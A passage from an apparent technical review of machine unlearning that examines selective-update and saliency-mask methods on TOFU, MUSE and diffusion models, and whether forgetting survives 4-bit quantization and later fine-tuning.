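The language experiment used Llama-2-7B and all three TOFU forget-set sizes. Bai and colleagues added SSU to two methods from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024). The *maximum entropy* method trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set. The *answer preservation* method trains it to reply "I don't know" to questions about forgotten authors, while keeping the original answers to other questions more likely than a refusal.

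The scores also come from Yuan and colleagues. Utility is the harmonic mean of six measures on the retain set, including text overlap, factual correctness and how repetitive the output is. The forgetting score is one minus the average of five of these measures on the forget set. The table gives the mean of the utility and forgetting scores, and the best possible value is 1.

| Authors forgotten | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy with SSU | Answer preservation | Answer preservation with SSU |
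|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8201 | 0.8538 | 0.7602 | 0.7856 |
| 10 | 0.8391 | 0.8342 | 0.7501 | 0.7562 |
| 20 | 0.8409 | 0.8519 | 0.7438 | 0.7475 |

The average gain is 0.0125, and the two cases with only two forgotten authors account for almost 80% of it. In the other four cases, the average gain is 0.004. One of these, maximum entropy with ten authors, got worse overall because utility fell from 0.752 to 0.728, while forgetting improved only from 0.926 to 0.941.

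The study gives no measure of variation between runs on TOFU. Zhong and colleagues ran the same two methods on the same model and got scores that differed from those in the table by up to 0.0036. The gains with two authors are much larger than that, but the gains from answer preservation with 10 and 20 authors are only 0.0061 and 0.0037.

DualOptim, which changes the optimizers, had a similar effect. With two forgotten authors, it improved maximum entropy by 0.028 and answer preservation by 0.014, while SSU improved them by 0.034 and 0.025. A gain of this size on TOFU therefore does not require selecting weights or directions.

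The experiment also does not isolate the effect of coordinate masks on language models. SSU used its spectral rule to select directions only in the attention layers' query, key and value matrices, which hold about a quarter of Llama-2-7B's weights. It used fixed coordinate masks for the feed-forward and other layers. The experiment included no version with only masks or only the spectral rule, so the gains cannot be credited to either part.

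### Are the gains larger on image models?

The table puts the improvements side by side. For TOFU, it averages the six cases.

| Model and task | Measure | Comparison method | Before | With SSU | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 10% | average gap | SalUn | 1.21 | 1.10 | 9% lower |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 50% | average gap | SalUn | 3.91 | 3.21 | 18% lower |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, 10% | average gap | SalUn | 7.40 | 5.35 | 28% lower |
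| Small diffusion model | FID | SalUn, published scores | 20.57 | 15.72 | 24% lower |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FID | SalUn | 1.55 | 1.24 | 20% lower |
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU | mean of utility and forgetting | two unmasked methods | 0.792 | 0.805 | 1.6% higher |

The percentage gain is smallest on the language model, partly because its metric uses a different scale. The best possible TOFU score is one, while the best possible average gap and FID are zero. If the TOFU gain were measured as a reduction in the distance from a perfect score, as the other gains are, it would be 6% instead of 1.6%, not far below the smallest classifier gain.

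The standards of success also differ. Classifiers are judged by how closely they match a retrained model, whereas this TOFU score improves the more the model forgets. Yuan and colleagues chose not to use TOFU's retrained model as the target because it invents plausible answers about authors it has never seen. GPT-4o judged 74% of the retrained model's answers on the forget set to be hallucinations.

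The selection rule also changed between tasks, with a keep ratio of 70% on CIFAR-10, 50% on Tiny ImageNet and both diffusion models, and 20% in Llama's attention layers. ResNet-18 and the two diffusion models are mainly convolutional, while Llama is a transformer. The study included no vision transformer, so a smaller gain on Llama could be due to its architecture as easily as to the move from images to text.

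## Does the forgetting last after fine-tuning or quantization?

The forgetting often does not last. Rounding an unlearned language model's weights to 4 bits can restore most of what it had forgotten. Training an unlearned image generator on ordinary pictures can bring back erased concepts, including some that SalUn had removed. It is unclear whether a saliency mask makes forgetting more or less durable, because most of the relevant experiments change something else along with the mask.

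### Why a mask could help or hurt

A mask protects a model's other abilities by leaving much of the network unchanged, but this may also make the forgetting easier to undo. Only the changed weights suppress the forgotten knowledge, so anything that reverses those changes can bring it back. In classifiers, a linear probe can recover a forgotten class after SalUn even with those changes in place.

However, a mask can make each selected weight move further. Suppose a network has four weights with forget gradients of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and unlearning has to change the loss by 1. If all four weights move equally far, each has to move about 0.1, because the gradients add up to 10. If a saliency mask selects only the first two, their gradients add up to 7, so each has to move about 0.14. The gradients of a random pair add up to 5 on average, so each weight would have to move about 0.2.

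Rounding is less likely to erase a large change to a weight than a small one. By this rough estimate, a mask could make forgetting more durable, and a random mask more so than a saliency mask, provided the developer trains each model until it has forgotten the same amount. If the learning rate and number of steps are fixed instead, a mask reduces the total change without making the selected weights move further.

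### What 4-bit rounding does to an unlearned model

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a model needs less memory. In their 2024 study of quantized language models, Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest version, which rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

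Here N is the number of bits, and the maximum is over a block of weights. In their example the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change survives.

A small change can survive 4-bit rounding if the weight lies near a rounding boundary. Moving from 12 to 13, for instance, changes the rounded value from 0 to 25. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.5 has a 2% chance of crossing a boundary at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits.

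Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization on both halves of MUSE, using models with 7 billion weights. They ran each method alone and with a retain loss, which was either ordinary training on the retain set or a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. With a retain loss, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

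The table shows their results for the Harry Potter half. The first two measures are for the forgotten novels, so lower is better, and the third is for the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim: full | Verbatim: 4-bit | Knowledge: full | Knowledge: 4-bit | Retained: full | Retained: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
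| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Negative preference, retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| Negative preference, KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

The 83% appears to be relative to the original model after the same rounding, which itself lowers the scores. It also includes knowledge that a retrained model would have. After rounding, the retrained model scores 24.1 on the knowledge measure and the original scores 36.8. The four unlearned models are between about 60% and 83% of the way from the retrained model's score to the original's.

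The size of the rebound is also uncertain for three of the four methods, because a later comparison in the study lists higher full-precision scores for them but the same 4-bit scores. For negative preference optimization with retain training, the full-precision knowledge score is 27.4 in that comparison instead of 13.4, which would make the rise to 31.9 much smaller.

At 8 bits, the models forgot roughly as much as at full precision. At 4 bits, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, preserved the forgetting no better than simple rounding.

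Rounding can also restore some of the knowledge that a model was meant to keep but lost during unlearning. Negative preference optimization without a retain loss reduced the retained-knowledge score on the news articles to zero, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 27.9. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation that rounding moves the weights back towards the original model. They say that unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly because of the retain loss and low learning rates, typically 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

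In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much the weights of Llama-2-7B changed when it unlearned MUSE news articles through gradient ascent with retain training. The average weight changed by 0.00003 and the most affected one by 0.0165, while a 4-bit quantization step computed for the whole network would be 0.268. About 83% of the weights did not change at all, although no mask froze them, probably because most updates were too small to register at 16-bit precision. Unmasked unlearning can therefore leave more weights unchanged than SalUn's default mask would freeze.

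Even with a separate quantization step for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights had the same 4-bit value as in the original model. But the share was still 99.00% at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting survived, so it is a poor predictor of how much knowledge returns. Weights that cross a rounding boundary change by a whole step, so a few of them can account for much of the total change. Quantizers also often use a finer step for each small block of weights, which would preserve more changes than these figures suggest.

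### SURE: fewer modules and a higher learning rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, combines a saliency mask with larger updates. They considered a mask over individual weights impractical for large language models, although WAGLE computed one for a model of the same size in about four minutes. SURE instead gives each module, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer, a single score:

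$$s_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_f(\theta_o) \big\rVert$$

This score is the size of the forget gradient over all the weights θ_i in module i. SURE updates only the modules with the highest scores, which in the Harry Potter experiments were the top 1% or 10%, depending on the method. The learning rate in those experiments was 0.0001, ten times the usual rate. If the size is the square root of the summed squares, modules with more weights will tend to score higher, even if their individual weights are no more important.

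The table compares the models after 4-bit rounding.

| Method | Verbatim: standard | Verbatim: SURE | Knowledge: standard | Knowledge: SURE | Retained: standard | Retained: SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 17.9 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 4.8 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 75.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| Negative preference, retain training | 66.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
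| Negative preference, KL penalty | 70.9 | 16.1 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

SURE made the models much less able to recite the novels, but its effect on their knowledge of the novels' contents was much less consistent. With the last method, the knowledge score was slightly higher than without SURE. That model also scored 37.8 before quantization, so it had already forgotten less. Scores for knowledge the models were meant to keep fell in all four cases, by 6 to 16 points.

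Gradient ascent with retain training had the best forgetting result but damaged other abilities. At full precision, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 6.7 to zero. The TruthfulQA figure may be a misprint, because random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score far above 0.2%. If the 0.2 is a fraction rather than a percentage, the true score is 20%, still a large drop.

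SURE looks better on the news articles. After 4-bit rounding, the four SURE models had verbatim scores between 19 and 21 and knowledge scores between 29 and 36, close to the retrained model's 18.5 and 36.0. But on the privacy test, they still showed nearly as much sign of having trained on the forgotten articles as the original model did. They scored between −96 and −100, compared with −99.8 for the original model and about zero for the retrained one.

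### Does SURE's mask make forgetting more durable?

SURE changes both the mask and the learning rate, and in three of the four Harry Potter runs the weight of the retain loss as well. To isolate the mask, Zhang and colleagues removed it and kept the higher learning rate, adjusting the other settings for each method. These results are all at full precision:

| Method | Knowledge of novels: no mask | Knowledge of novels: mask | Retained: no mask | Retained: mask |
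|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 2.6 | 25.3 | 1.6 | 46.5 |
| Negative preference, retain training | 10.9 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 46.1 |
| Negative preference, KL penalty | 0.0 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 49.4 |

With three of the methods, the mask kept the higher learning rate from destroying the model's retained knowledge. Negative preference optimization with retain training was the exception, as it both forgot more and retained more without the mask. The mask still improved its TruthfulQA score from 27.3 to 39.5, so it protected some abilities outside the retain set.

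The mask therefore makes a high learning rate easier to tolerate, but in most cases the model also forgets less. The comparison includes no 4-bit results, so it cannot show whether the mask also makes forgetting more durable. It also includes no test of randomly chosen modules, so any small set of modules might have protected the model equally well.

A separate test on the news articles suggests that the forgetting lasts because of the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of modules updated from 50% to 1% with two unlearning methods, and report that quantization did not restore the forgotten knowledge at any setting. If lasting forgetting required a narrow mask, the models with half their modules updated should have recovered more of that knowledge.

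### QUAIL's attempt to make changes survive

Mishra and Mehreen tried to force larger changes without a mask. Their method adds a loss on the *logits*, the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \operatorname{mean}_k\, \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - |u_k - o_k|\big)$$

Here o_k and u_k are the logits of token k in the original and unlearned models, and the mean covers all possible tokens. Training therefore pushes each logit on the forget set at least 0.5 away from its original value.

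A gap of this size does not have to force the weights across rounding boundaries, although Mishra and Mehreen argue that it does. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, which is how unlearning works at full precision. A model could also satisfy the loss by adding 0.5 to every logit, which would leave its probabilities unchanged.

The results on the news articles do not support the abstract's claim that the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits. The 4-bit model's verbatim score was 24.4 without the extra loss and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, across ten combinations of settings. The original model scored 36.2. The 4-bit model's knowledge score was 49.5 without the extra loss and between 47.4 and 53.1 with it.

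In the setting that Mishra and Mehreen single out as best, the model had hardly forgotten anything even before quantization, with a knowledge score of 54.7. In their second test, which used posts containing misinformation, the unlearned models had slightly higher memory scores than the original. Because these models had forgotten little or nothing, the tests cannot show whether forgetting survives quantization.

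### Erased images can return after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an image generator to add a new subject or style. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such fine-tuning brings back concepts that an earlier developer had removed. The researchers applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen images that were of the same general kind but did not contain the erased concept. After removing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities.

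The table shows how often an automatic judge still detected the erased concept, for SalUn and five of the other methods. *ScissorHands*, like SalUn, first selects influential weights. *UCE* calculates new weights for the cross-attention layers directly instead of training them, and *MACE* combines such an edit with some training.

| Method | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Iron Man: before | Iron Man: after | Three objects: before | Three objects: after |
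|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| ScissorHands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

After fine-tuning, SalUn's forgetting of celebrities almost disappeared. Its results on objects are weak evidence about durability, because the model still produced the objects 83% of the time before fine-tuning. The same is true of unsafe content, where SalUn's score rose from 84.0% to 87.2%. Forgetting was complete before fine-tuning only on the Iron Man task, and the character returned in 10% of images afterward.

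Forgetting of celebrities lasted no better with the two methods that select salient weights than with ESD and EraseDiff. The methods use different losses, however, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting weights. UCE did best, perhaps because it edits the cross-attention layers directly. Suriyakumar and colleagues also varied which weights ESD could change, and found that changing all of them prevented only slightly more recovery than changing the cross-attention layers alone.

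They offer a theoretical explanation based on a simplified linear model, in which fine-tuning restores a concept if its gradients partly point in the directions that unlearning suppressed. They conclude that any overlap is enough, but their mathematical bound is weaker. It depends on the smallest overlap across all fine-tuning directions, which is zero if even one direction is unrelated to the concept. In that case the bound doesn't guarantee any recovery, although some may still occur.

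How much of the forgotten content returns also depends on the fine-tuning data. Cheng and colleagues removed the style "Abstractionism" from the UnlearnCanvas model and then trained it for eight more passes over other pictures. The forgetting score is the share of images that no longer show the style.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After training on one other style | After training on a random mix |
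|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 89% | 82% | 13% |
| MiM-MU | 97% | 90% | 86% |

With the random mix, SalUn's score had already fallen to 11% after two passes. Fine-tuning on pictures in a single other style did little harm to the forgetting, so a test that uses only one kind of fine-tuning data could make SalUn look durable. MiM-MU uses neither a mask nor a retain set, so forgetting can last without a mask.

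Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that retain losses keep a diffusion model's weights close to their original values, so further training can return the model to its earlier state. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for language models. The argument applies with or without a mask.

### A comparison with random and unmasked runs

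*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares a chosen mask, a random mask and no mask after fine-tuning, but the chosen mask is not based on forget gradients. Li, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 on unrelated subjects, such as cats and backpacks, and identified the attention heads whose outputs changed least. They reasoned that later fine-tuning tends to pull these heads back towards their original behaviour, so unlearning should change other weights instead.

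They tested this by removing guns from the model with different heads frozen. They then fine-tuned it for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog and checked how often ordinary prompts produced a gun:

| Heads frozen during unlearning | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% |
| 30 random heads | 2% | 4% |
| 30 least stable heads | 0% | 4% |
| 30 most stable heads | 0% | 6% |

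Freezing 30 heads prevented most of the recovery, regardless of which heads were chosen. The scores move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test images, so 4% and 6% would differ by one image. Unlearned image models are generally more vulnerable to deliberately chosen prompts. On some of these prompts, the stable heads did better than random ones, but most of that lead existed before fine-tuning.

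This is the best evidence here that a mask can make forgetting more durable, and it weakens the concern that forgetting is easier to undo when a model stays close to the original. However, it covers only one erased concept and one short fine-tuning task, with no measure of variation between runs, and Li and colleagues did not test SalUn.

None of the other studies in this section makes the same three-way comparison. For SalUn, it would mean comparing unlearning with a saliency mask, a random mask and no mask. All three models would need to be tuned to the same level of forgetting and utility before quantization or fine-tuning. Otherwise, a model that forgot less would seem more durable because it had less to recover.
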